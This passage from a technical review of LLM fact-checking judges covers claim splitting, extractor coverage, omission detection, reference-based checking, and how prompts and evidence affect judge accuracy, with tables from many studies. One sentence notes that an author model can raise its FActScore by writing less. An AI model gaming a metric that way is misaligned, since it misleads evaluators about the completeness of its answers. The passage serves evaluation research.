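When GPT-4o mini judged the FELM answers, having a model review and repair FActScore's splits raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%. Much of this gain only recovered accuracy lost by splitting, since the judge scored 65.3% on whole answers. The repair prompt also let the model leave a text whole.

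But repair can introduce new problems. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) proved in *CREDENCE* that, assuming a perfect grammar parser, a repair loop with fixed rules can't increase the number of claims that still combine several statements. They showed that a language model can increase it when repairing its own splits. They also had a program check whether every name, date and number in the original appeared in at least one claim. Before repair, the splits kept between 82% and 100% of them, depending on the model and the texts. This check takes little compute, but it would miss an error such as the footbridge opening in 2022 and closing in 2019, because both years would still appear.

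Errors in splitting a text aren't always common or serious. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits examined by hand. Most were minor, none involved lost or invented content, and correcting them made little difference to the scores.

### Claims that never reach the judge

An extractor selects the parts of a text that are worth checking, and the judge doesn't receive the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson tested this selection on answers from Microsoft Copilot. They divided each sentence into pieces of information, classified each piece as checkable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included it. Claimify is their extractor, and DnD is an earlier one that splits text into claims and decontextualises them in a single prompt.

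| Extractor | Checkable content covered | Uncheckable content left out | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |

GPT-4o did both the extraction and the scoring, but the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

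These figures limit how many errors the whole pipeline can catch. Suppose a judge has 80% recall and the extractor is equally likely to miss true and false content. The pipeline would then catch about 74% of the errors with DnD's claims and 45% with VeriScore's. The percentage of supported claims that FActScore and SAFE report wouldn't reveal the loss, because it goes up when an extractor drops a false claim.

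Extracting more claims can add errors. Of the claims DnD extracted, 11% didn't follow from the text, so the judge might flag something the author model never wrote. Claimify, by contrast, can lose clear claims, because it drops the whole sentence when it can't resolve an ambiguity in it.

Splitting a text can also remove context that a claim needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a podcast guest argues for government regulation in a discussion of electric vehicles. The claim that the guest "supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find the same person opposing regulation of healthcare. Adding the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some of these changes may have come from differences between the searches for the two versions of a claim.

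Some pipelines check only claims that carry a citation. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that reports don't repeat a citation after every sentence that relies on it. In their example, a report cites a source for the record efficiency of a type of solar cell, then explains the gain in the next sentence without a citation. Their system traces the second sentence back to the first and checks it against the same source. If it traces a sentence to the wrong source, the claim will usually count as unsupported, so checking more claims this way can also cause more false alarms.

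### Does each claim need its own evidence?

An experiment can show whether splitting helps the judge itself only if the evidence stays the same. *MiniCheck* tested this on datasets in which people had labelled sentences as supported or unsupported by a document. GPT-4 judged each sentence whole, then judged its two to four atomic facts against the same document. In the split version, the sentence counted as supported only if every fact was supported.

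GPT-4's average balanced accuracy was 75.3% on whole sentences and 75.6% on split ones, while the cost rose from $107 to $212. Among smaller specialised judges, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. *MiniCheck* concludes that splitting isn't worth the cost in this setting, although it may still help retrieve the right documents. The averages don't show whether GPT-4 became stricter with split sentences.

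Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether each sub-claim needs its own evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had annotators label each one and mark the passages that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In some conditions, all the evidence for the rumour was repeated after every sub-claim, while in others each sub-claim came with only its own passages.

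| What the judge received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, evidence repeated | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, own evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Sub-claims without labels, evidence repeated | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Sub-claims without labels, own evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |

Splitting a text into sub-claims clearly helped when each sub-claim had its own evidence and a correct label. Repeating the same evidence for every sub-claim gave a smaller gain in F1 that wasn't statistically significant. Akhter and colleagues conclude that matching evidence to sub-claims is the main bottleneck.

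But the human labels matter at least as much. They showed the judge whether each part of the rumour was true, false or unverified, information a real pipeline wouldn't have. Without them, the matched evidence gave a lower F1 than the unsplit rumour, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher. On two other datasets, the researchers could test only repeated evidence without labels. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and from 0.737 to 0.725 on the other, but the second drop wasn't significant.

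The researchers then replaced the human labels with labels from Qwen3-14B. F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Wrong labels therefore did much more harm when the judge had to find the relevant passage among all the others.

A second labeller, a small neural network trained for the task, answered "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. It labelled fewer sub-claims correctly, yet the final F1 was only slightly lower with matched evidence (0.584) and slightly higher with repeated evidence (0.442). Akhter and colleagues take this as a sign that abstaining does less damage than a confident wrong label. That is plausible, but the two labellers differed in many other ways, and the network's results varied widely between runs. The network also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, against 31% for Qwen3-14B, so a pipeline that treats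 "unverified" as a pass would accept nearly all of them.

### Training the splitter to suit the judge

If the best claim size depends on the judge, a pipeline could learn how finely to split a text. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that different judges were most confident at different claim sizes. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a small model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

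DyDecomp splits a text into smaller claims and decides after each split whether to split again. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices. The reward is the rise in the judge's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". This training doesn't require a correct label for every small claim, but a judge can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

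DyDecomp's splits generally raised both confidence and accuracy on claims written by the search assistant Perplexity. On four-fact claims written by ChatGPT, switching from FActScore's splits to DyDecomp's raised confidence with retrieved evidence from 0.616 to 0.644 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 65%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too weak for these harder claims.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes DAD, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to split texts into claims. DAD learned first from a much larger model's examples, and was then rewarded for both the quality of its claims and the correctness of the final verdicts. With MiniCheck checking the claims, DAD's splits led to an average balanced accuracy of 71.4% over six test settings, compared with 69.6% for VeriScore's instructions and 64.3%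 for FActScore's. DAD produced about 8 claims per text, compared with about 23 for FActScore's instructions. The study didn't test MiniCheck on whole texts, so it doesn't show whether splitting improved accuracy over not splitting.

DyDecomp averaged only 1.7 claims per text in the same comparison. On the long Bing Chat answers, its pipeline had the highest F1, but its errors were heavily skewed toward one type.

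| Splitter | Supported answers passed | Unsupported answers caught | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 93.7% | 8.0% | 67.6 | 50.9% |
| DAD | 61.1% | 50.0% | 59.2 | 55.5% |

DyDecomp's pipeline accepted 92% of the unsupported answers. The paper calls the score macro-F1, but the published rates match F1 for supported answers alone, which would explain why such a lenient pipeline ranked first. By the formulas in the opening section, d' is about 0.1 for DyDecomp and 0.3 for DAD, so DAD caught many more errors mostly because its threshold for accepting an answer was stricter.

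Magomere and colleagues attribute DyDecomp's low recall to its large claims. A search on a long claim with one false detail will mostly find evidence that supports the rest of the claim. This explanation is reasonable, but DyDecomp also used a different judge, Llama 3 8B, which may also have lowered recall.

DAD's performance depended on the judge. When the researchers replaced MiniCheck with ClearCheck-8B, another specialised judge, the pipeline flagged far too many Bing Chat answers and F1 dropped from 59.2 to 18.7. A splitter tuned to one judge may need retesting when the judge changes.

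### Does splitting still help weaker judges more?

Hu and colleagues concluded that splitting helps weak judges and tends to hurt strong ones. Their results support this on average, even when measured by balanced accuracy instead of F1. Over all their datasets and splitting methods, AlignScore improved in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. MiniCheck improved in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 9, with average losses of 1.3 and 1.1 points. But AlignScore started close to chance on every dataset and never got above 57%, so it still wasn't a useful judge after splitting.

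Later tests with small models don't show a dependable benefit. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on numerical claims with and without splitting them into yes-or-no questions, using ten reasoning attempts per claim. With a majority vote, macro-F1 was 46.2 without splitting and 46.4 with it. When a trained model picked the best attempt, splitting lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.8. Chungkham and colleagues found that some questions drew attention to side issues, and that repeated attempts already covered different parts of a claim. Qwen3-14B, a small reasoning model, also lost accuracy on one of Akhter and colleagues' datasets when the evidence was merely repeated.

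None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026 as the judge, so they can't settle what happens with one. Hu and colleagues' explanation of their results does give a way to think about it. In simplified form, splitting helps when:

A(small) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the judge's accuracy on small claims or whole texts when nothing else goes wrong. E is the chance that splitting or retrieval spoils the result, and e is the chance that retrieval spoils it when the text isn't split. The researchers didn't measure E or e, so the following numbers are invented.

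| Judge | A(whole) | A(small) | e | E | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 85% | 5% | 15% | 67% | 72% |
| Strong | 88% | 92% | 5% | 15% | 84% | 78% |
| Strong, with better splitting | 88% | 92% | 5% | 7% | 84% | 86% |

Splitting a text into small claims helps a stronger judge less, which fits the 2024 results. But newer models can also write better splits and searches, which lowers E and, in the last row, turns the loss into a small gain. Fewer false alarms would also help. Under the one-bad-claim rule, cutting the share of sound claims that a judge wrongly flags from 3% to 0.2% would reduce the share of sound 20-claim texts that fail from 46% to about 4%.

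If the judge is very good, splitting a text into small claims may make little difference to the overall verdict. It can still be worth the extra work when someone needs to know which claim is wrong, or when a search on the whole text would miss the evidence for one of its parts.

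## How do judges miss what an answer leaves out?

Splitting an answer into claims gives a judge a list that doesn't include anything the answer should have said but didn't. An answer whose claims are all true can therefore pass even if it leaves out something important, like the cracked bearing in the footbridge summary.

FActScore reports the percentage of claims that are supported. This measure has the same gap, and an author model can raise its score by writing less. A biography with seven true claims and three false ones scores 70%. Cutting it to a single true claim raises the score to 100%.

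To find an omission, a judge needs to compare the answer with a list of what it should include, drawn from a reference answer, a source document or the judge's own standard for a good answer.

### A gap gives the judge nothing to check

Models can miss omissions even when they have the complete text to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models from early 2025 a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. On poems, three of the models had F1 scores between 30% and 74%. When lines were inserted instead of removed, the same models scored nearly 99.5%. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, which probably made them easy to spot. But marking each gap with a placeholder also raised scores by 35.7% on average, so the models did much better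 when the copy contained something to find.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when models reviewed answer keys made of word lists. The models caught wrongly included words six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some of that difference came from false alarms. On lists defined by a simple spelling rule, the detection rate was 30 percentage points above the false-alarm rate for extra words and 9 points above it for missing words, and the 9-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a reviewer can challenge a listed word, but has to compile the list again to find a missing one.

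People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

If a judge has a reference answer, it can instead split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of instructing a judge. In each case, the judge saw a question, a reference and an answer, and labelled the answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". The judge did everything in one call, unlike the multi-stage pipelines in the previous section.

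One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 as the start of construction and 26 October 1928 as the start of work on the arch. The answer gives only the 1923 date. The table shows how the judge should treat this answer under each instruction, and the verdicts Zhang published from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Instruction | What the judge has to check | Verdict |
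|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | Is the 1923 date in the reference? | Supported |
| Rubric | Is the whole answer correct, complete and free of unsupported detail? | Partially supported |
| Split the reference | Does the answer give the 1923 date? Does it give the 1928 date? | Partially supported |
| Split both | All the claims in both texts | Not published |

When the judge splits the answer into claims, the answer's only claim passes, and the judge never checks for the 1928 date. When it splits the reference, the date becomes an item that the answer fails to cover. Splitting both should also reveal the omission. With the rubric, Opus noticed the missing date but called it supplementary and gave the answer four points out of five.

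Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two answers, making 400 items per dataset. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". The other depended on the dataset:

- ASQA has ambiguous questions, with references that cover several readings. The second answer covered only the first half of the dataset's list of readings, and Zhang labelled it "partially supported".
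- QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. The second answer kept the first half of the list, also labelled "partially supported".
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The second answer was usually such a misconception, labelled "unsupported".

Three judges received all four instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received two. The table shows each judge's accuracy on ASQA and, in brackets, the share of partial answers it labelled as partial.

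| Instruction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% (55.5%) | 56.5% (16%) | 55.0% (12.5%) | 71.5% (43%) |
| Rubric | 85.0% (70%) | 72.0% (46.5%) | 69.8% (45.5%) | 81.0% (62%) |
| Split the reference | 97.5% (95%) | 93.3% (87%) | 86.8% (74.5%) | – |
| Split both | 90.0% (80%) | 80.3% (61%) | 75.5% (52%) | – |

Splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the rubric and used 16% to 19% more tokens. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the rubric and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Splitting both used 71% to 74% more tokens than the rubric but was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. Zhang does not explain why. Perhaps the list of answer claims, all of them supported, made the judge more likely to choose "supported".

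The higher accuracy did not bring more false alarms. In the published figures, judges that split the reference wrongly flagged at most 1% of the complete answers, compared with up to 6% for the rubric. But this test could hardly detect a judge that was too strict, because the complete answers were exact copies of the reference and would have passed even if the judge required every detail.

It is also unclear how much writing the list of claims helped. All the prompts asked for the verdict before the lists, and in about 70% of the calls that split the reference, the output contained only the requested fields. If the models kept to the requested order, they usually gave the verdict before writing the list. The gain may therefore have come from telling the judge to check coverage, or from reasoning that the output didn't show.

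On QAMPARI, the rubric was already 99.3–99.8% accurate, so splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens for almost no gain. Missing names are probably easy to notice when both texts are short lists. Splitting the answer was again less accurate, at 92.8–97.5%.

### When the error is a contradiction

The ranking reversed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, and splitting the answer was more accurate than using the rubric. Accuracy was 96.3–97.8% with splitting and 93.0–97.0% with the rubric. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, but not for the other two judges. Splitting also used slightly fewer tokens.

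Some of this difference may come from how severely the judge rated an error. For example, one question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference says it depends on the country, while the wrong answer says the right-hand side. Opus called this answer "unsupported" when it split the answer, but "partially supported" when it used the rubric. Zhang's scoring counts the second verdict as a mistake, but a pipeline that flags everything short of "supported" would have caught the error either way.

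Splitting the reference also worked well on TruthfulQA, with 95.5–98.5% accuracy, because an answer that repeats a misconception doesn't cover the reference's claims. But the judge checks only those claims, so it would miss a different kind of error, an invented fact added to an answer that covers the whole reference. None of the three datasets includes such answers, so the high scores don't reflect this kind of error.

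### Does it help to ask for completeness?

The rubric included an instruction to consider completeness, but the main answer-splitting prompt did not. To test whether this explained the gap, Zhang tried a version of that prompt with a request for "factual accuracy and completeness". On 50 ASQA items, Opus scored 78% with or without the request, and 88–94% with three wordings of the rubric. Sonnet scored 76% with the request and 88% with the rubric.

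Another test on the same items suggests that the output format matters. Zhang kept the rubric and told the judge not to split the answer, but had it fill in the fields from the answer-splitting prompt instead of the rubric's own. Opus's score fell from 88% to 80%, and GPT-4.1's from 72% to 62%. When the judges did split the answer, they scored 78% and 58%, so most of the loss appeared when only the fields and the instructions for filling them in changed. The rubric's fields include one for unsupported or missing points, while the answer-splitting fields mention only claims. Each item is worth two percentage points, so the drops from changing the fields amount to four or five answers.

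Asking a judge to check for completeness can also make it stricter without making it much better at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one judge had to decide whether a consultation transcript supported everything in a clinical note. When the researchers told it to check for missing information too, it flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions instead of 9.6%, but its false-alarm rate also rose from 7.4% to 32.1%. Its d', which measures how well it distinguished notes with omissions from those without, rose only from 0.14 to 0.27. The omission-targeted prompt in Park and colleagues' experiment had a similar side effect.

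### Is an incomplete answer wrong?

The answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge gives a correct date for the start of construction. Whether a judge should flag the answer depends on whether the label measures correctness or coverage of the reference.

Zhang labelled 60 of the items by hand for factual correctness. These labels matched the constructed ones on all 40 items from TruthfulQA and QAMPARI, but on only 11 of the 20 from ASQA. In the other nine, Zhang accepted an answer whose constructed label was "partial". One of these answers gave the correct date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, but left out the date it had passed earlier that year.

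The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were right under each set of labels.

| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | Zhang's | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang's | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Zhang's | 55 | 53 | 52 |

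The ranking reverses for all three judges. This is weak evidence that splitting the answer is the better way to check correctness, because it beats the rubric by only one or two items and a single person wrote the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. But the reversal shows that a judge can look best or worst depending on how the answers are labelled.

Some of the nine omissions could matter to a reader. For example, one answer to a question about when the game Fortnite would come out on Android gave only the August 2018 date for Samsung devices. Owners of other phones would have needed the date of the general release, two months later.

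Zhang also tested judges on answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote to 50 ASQA questions, labelling the full answers "supported" and shortened copies "partially supported". Judges that split the reference accepted 19–36% of the full answers, while judges using the rubric accepted 30–74% and judges that split the answer accepted 34–66%. The judges that split the reference also labelled 75–78% of the shortened copies as partial, so they flagged full and shortened answers at similar rates. Overall, the rubric was more accurate than splitting the reference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, and one point less accurate for Opus.

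The labels in this test are poor because nobody checked whether the full answers covered the reference, and 25 of the 100 "shortened" copies differed from the full answer only by an extra full stop. Many of the flags may be justified if the standard is complete coverage. Even so, a pipeline that used this method with ASQA's broad references would flag most of the answers these two models wrote, which the test with exact copies could not show.

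### Measures of factual recall

Researchers who score author models face the same problem, and some add a measure of factual recall. This is a property of the answer, unlike the judge's own recall. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it as:

factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

The footbridge source contains five facts: the opening date, the cost, the county's share, the cracked bearing and the six-week closure. With the cost corrected, the summary covers the cost, the share and the closure. If "spring 2019" counts as covering "14 May 2019", factual recall is 80%, and otherwise it is 60%. Matching can be harder than this, because it may take several statements in an answer to cover one reference fact. An answer with 20 statements has more than a million possible combinations of them.

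The formula gives every fact equal weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes weighting reference facts by relevance and salience. If the cracked bearing counted three times as much as each other fact, the summary's score would fall from 80% to 57%.

An earlier approach, introduced alongside SAFE, uses no reference facts. It sets a target number of supported facts, K, and gives full marks to any answer that reaches it. If K is 20, an answer with 20 true but trivial facts gets full marks even if it leaves out the main point. Readers also can't tell from the score which fact is missing.

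Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding facts missing from an answer. One split the answer and the source texts into small claims and compared them in pairs. Another used each text to answer a set of questions and compared the results, as QAGS does. The simplest asked a model, in a single call, to list the facts the answer covered and those it missed. The researchers checked 50 outputs from each method by hand and found that 48% were fully correct for the paired claims, 66% for the questions and 88% for the single call.

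This fits Zhang's ASQA results, because the single call also starts from the content of the sources. But the single call was less consistent across models than the question method, and on long texts it sometimes failed to match facts that the answer worded differently. Each method ran on whichever model suited it best, so the method alone may not explain the differences.

Scores from different measures are not interchangeable. For the same set of answers by gpt-oss-120b, factual recall averaged 71% with the question method and 83% with the single call.

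### Turning missing facts into a verdict

A long source contains many facts that a good text can leave out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a simple method that listed about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. The method flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

The researchers' own pipeline first lists the facts in the transcript without using the note. It then removes weak items, grades the rest by clinical severity and checks whether each one is in the note. It flags the note only if a critical fact is absent. A second method lists and checks the facts in a single call, in which the model can reason. The last two columns use the formulas from the opening section.

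| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 | +0.33 |
| Fact-list pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 | +1.31 |
| List and check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 | +0.94 |

Both methods that list facts were much better at telling faulty notes from clean ones, although they still missed most of the omissions. The two are about equally good at this, but the single call flags notes more readily. Some of the single call's advantage over the plain request may come from its extra reasoning, because an ordinary completeness prompt that allowed as much reasoning ranked faulty notes below their clean versions about as often.

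Giving the judge a list of facts helped, but having it judge each fact separately helped more. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score ranked faulty and clean notes correctly at a rate of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the fact list to its prompt raised the rate to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The rule for combining the verdicts also mattered, because averaging hid isolated omissions just as it hides isolated false claims. The list had about 38 facts, and clean notes covered 95.3% of them on average, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. Extending that rule to less important facts raised detection to 59.0% on the full set, but it also raised the false-alarm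 rate to 35.7%.

The pipeline also had the blind spot that Zhang's datasets could not test. Its coverage score ranked notes with added or altered content below their clean versions at a rate of only 0.66, compared with 0.79–0.94 for ordinary judges and 0.98 for the single call. Both methods did poorly when a fact missing from one part of the note still appeared elsewhere, such as under another heading. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single call caught four.

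These results may overstate how well the pipeline works, because the researchers built the test notes by a similar process of listing facts from transcripts. On real notes from commercial products, the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% and the single call's rose to 44.2%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since the reviewers who had cleared the notes could have missed omissions themselves.

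### When there is no reference

Often the answer is the only text a judge can split into parts, so the judge has to decide what a complete answer would contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chatbot answers to patients' questions. The judges' AUROC scores for telling complete answers from incomplete ones were between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

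Checklists did not help when judges had to write their own. On one of the two datasets, judges that generated criteria and checked the answer against them scored 0.50–0.51. On the other dataset, judges using criteria written by clinicians scored 0.85–0.93, but these scores are inflated because the labels came from another model's grading against the same criteria.

Worked examples and an instruction to look for omissions mostly lowered the threshold for flagging an answer. On the dataset where 34% of the answers were incomplete, they raised GPT-5 mini's recall from 52% to 82%. Its AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.56, and its precision was 38%, barely better than flagging every answer would achieve.

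Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

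## How much does framing matter beside the model and the evidence?

A developer who wants a judge to miss fewer errors can rewrite its instructions, choose a different model or give it better evidence. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared all three for AI reviewers of scientific papers. They had language models plant 357 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were mathematical mistakes, inconsistent numbers, misdescribed citations and general problems, such as an abstract that contradicted the results. Each paper had three faulty copies, usually with four errors each, and one clean copy.

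Twelve systems reviewed the copies, and a panel of three language models decided which planted errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked the panel's decisions for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel had credited a review with finding an error that the researcher thought the review had missed.

### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Three models reviewed the papers with three different prompts. The shortest was one sentence asking for a referee report. The second, at 471 words, named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples. The third, at almost 6,000 words, added detailed instructions for checking each kind. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found. The figures in brackets show the share of its objections to the clean papers that were clearly wrong.

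| Model and papers | One sentence | Error types named | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% (9.2%) | 76.1% (21.4%) | 81.1% (13.0%) |
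| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% (5.9%) | 65.9% (10.9%) | 72.2% (11.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% (3.5%) | 48.9% (21.4%) | 51.1% (22.7%) |

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini on both sets of papers. The largest gain from changing the prompt was smaller, at 40 points for Gemini on machine-learning papers. The prompt still mattered a lot, especially for the weaker models, and the detailed instructions roughly halved the gap between the best and worst models.

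On astrophysics papers, the detailed instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection by only 0.8 points. The shorter list of error types raised it by 8.4 points, so the model had not reached its limit.

Some of the gap between models may arise because some report errors more readily than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro also listed far too few errors in Yang's grammar test. Models asked for a referee report weren't specifically told to check the equations, and they raised almost no objections to the mathematics or numbers in the clean papers. The longer prompts therefore changed what the models tried to check as well as how they checked it.

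Naming the error types produced most of the gain in detection, but on astrophysics papers it also led to a much larger share of wrong objections, mostly about mathematics. In the trading-code experiment, by contrast, naming the flaws reduced false alarms. The detailed instructions brought the share of wrong objections back down on astrophysics papers, but not consistently on machine-learning papers.

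The bracketed figures give the share of a model's objections that were wrong, so unlike the earlier false-alarm rates, they depend on how many valid objections the model also raised. For example, GPT-5.5 made 12 wrong objections to the clean machine-learning papers with the one-sentence prompt and 9 with the detailed instructions, but the share of wrong objections rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because its total objections fell from 131 to 69. The labels are also less certain than those for the planted errors, because the models judging general objections often disagreed with one another and no person checked their decisions.

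### Making the judge look up the evidence

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, fewer than it found without tools. With the detailed instructions, it found 61.0%, compared with 53.3% without tools. The agent wrote 21 checking scripts with the detailed instructions and none with the one-sentence prompt.

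Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, automatically selects claims that rest on citations, retrieves the cited papers and has a model compare each claim with its source. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, while none of the other 11 systems found more than 26.7%.

That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers. Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors there, while Claude Code and two of the models without tools found 58–60% using the detailed instructions. The models seem to know this literature better. General knowledge of the field was also enough to reject 14 of the 45 planted citation errors, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics, although Claude alone made this classification. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the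 models' improvement.

Skepthical's citation check missed errors mainly because it never selected the claims for checking. Overall, Skepthical did not find significantly more errors than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt. It combines models from three companies and makes many more calls, so the experiment can't isolate the value of its design.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, tested the effect of evidence more directly in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave judges the same 1,100 human-labelled claims with and without the source document. The balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. The document raised the score by about 0.2, while the choice among these models changed it by about 0.02, although the most expensive cost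 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

This seems to conflict with the peer-review result, possibly because the tasks were different. The reviewers all had the whole paper and had to find its errors, while these judges only had to decide whether the document supported a single claim. The choice of model may matter more when the judge has to search for errors, but the two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't confirm this.

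*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) reports an even stronger effect of withholding evidence. Seven small and medium-sized open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Without the reference answer, all seven accepted at least as large a share of the wrong answers as of the correct ones on the harder of two test sets. Only 24 of the 100 answers in that set were correct, so these rates are imprecise.

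Having the source does not always help this much. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When judges checked translations from English into two other languages, they found fewer errors with the source than without it.

### When a reference summary makes the judge worse

Many evaluation datasets include a reference answer written by a person, and it seems natural to show it to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, using 310 news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence as correct or faulty. The last two columns, discrimination and threshold, are calculated from the published rates.

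| What the judge saw beside the summary | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.63 | −1.16 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.65 | −1.36 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 1.52 | −0.25 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.97 | −1.00 |

Giving the judge the article made it much better at telling faulty sentences from correct ones and stopped it from flagging nearly everything. Adding the reference summary undid much of both improvements. A news article has many acceptable summaries, so a correct sentence may state something the reference leaves out. The judge seems to have treated such sentences as unsupported even when the article supported them.

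A reference helped when each question had only one correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and false answers to quiz questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the reference nor the source text, 0.852 with the source text and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the gain from the reference is automatic, because a correct answer repeats it. But the judge also caught slightly more false answers with the reference (88%) than with the source text (85%).

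The judge raised more false alarms with an irrelevant source than with no source. When given a source that belonged to a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. It also found more of the real errors with the irrelevant source than with none, probably because it flagged more overall.

### How much of the source does the judge need?

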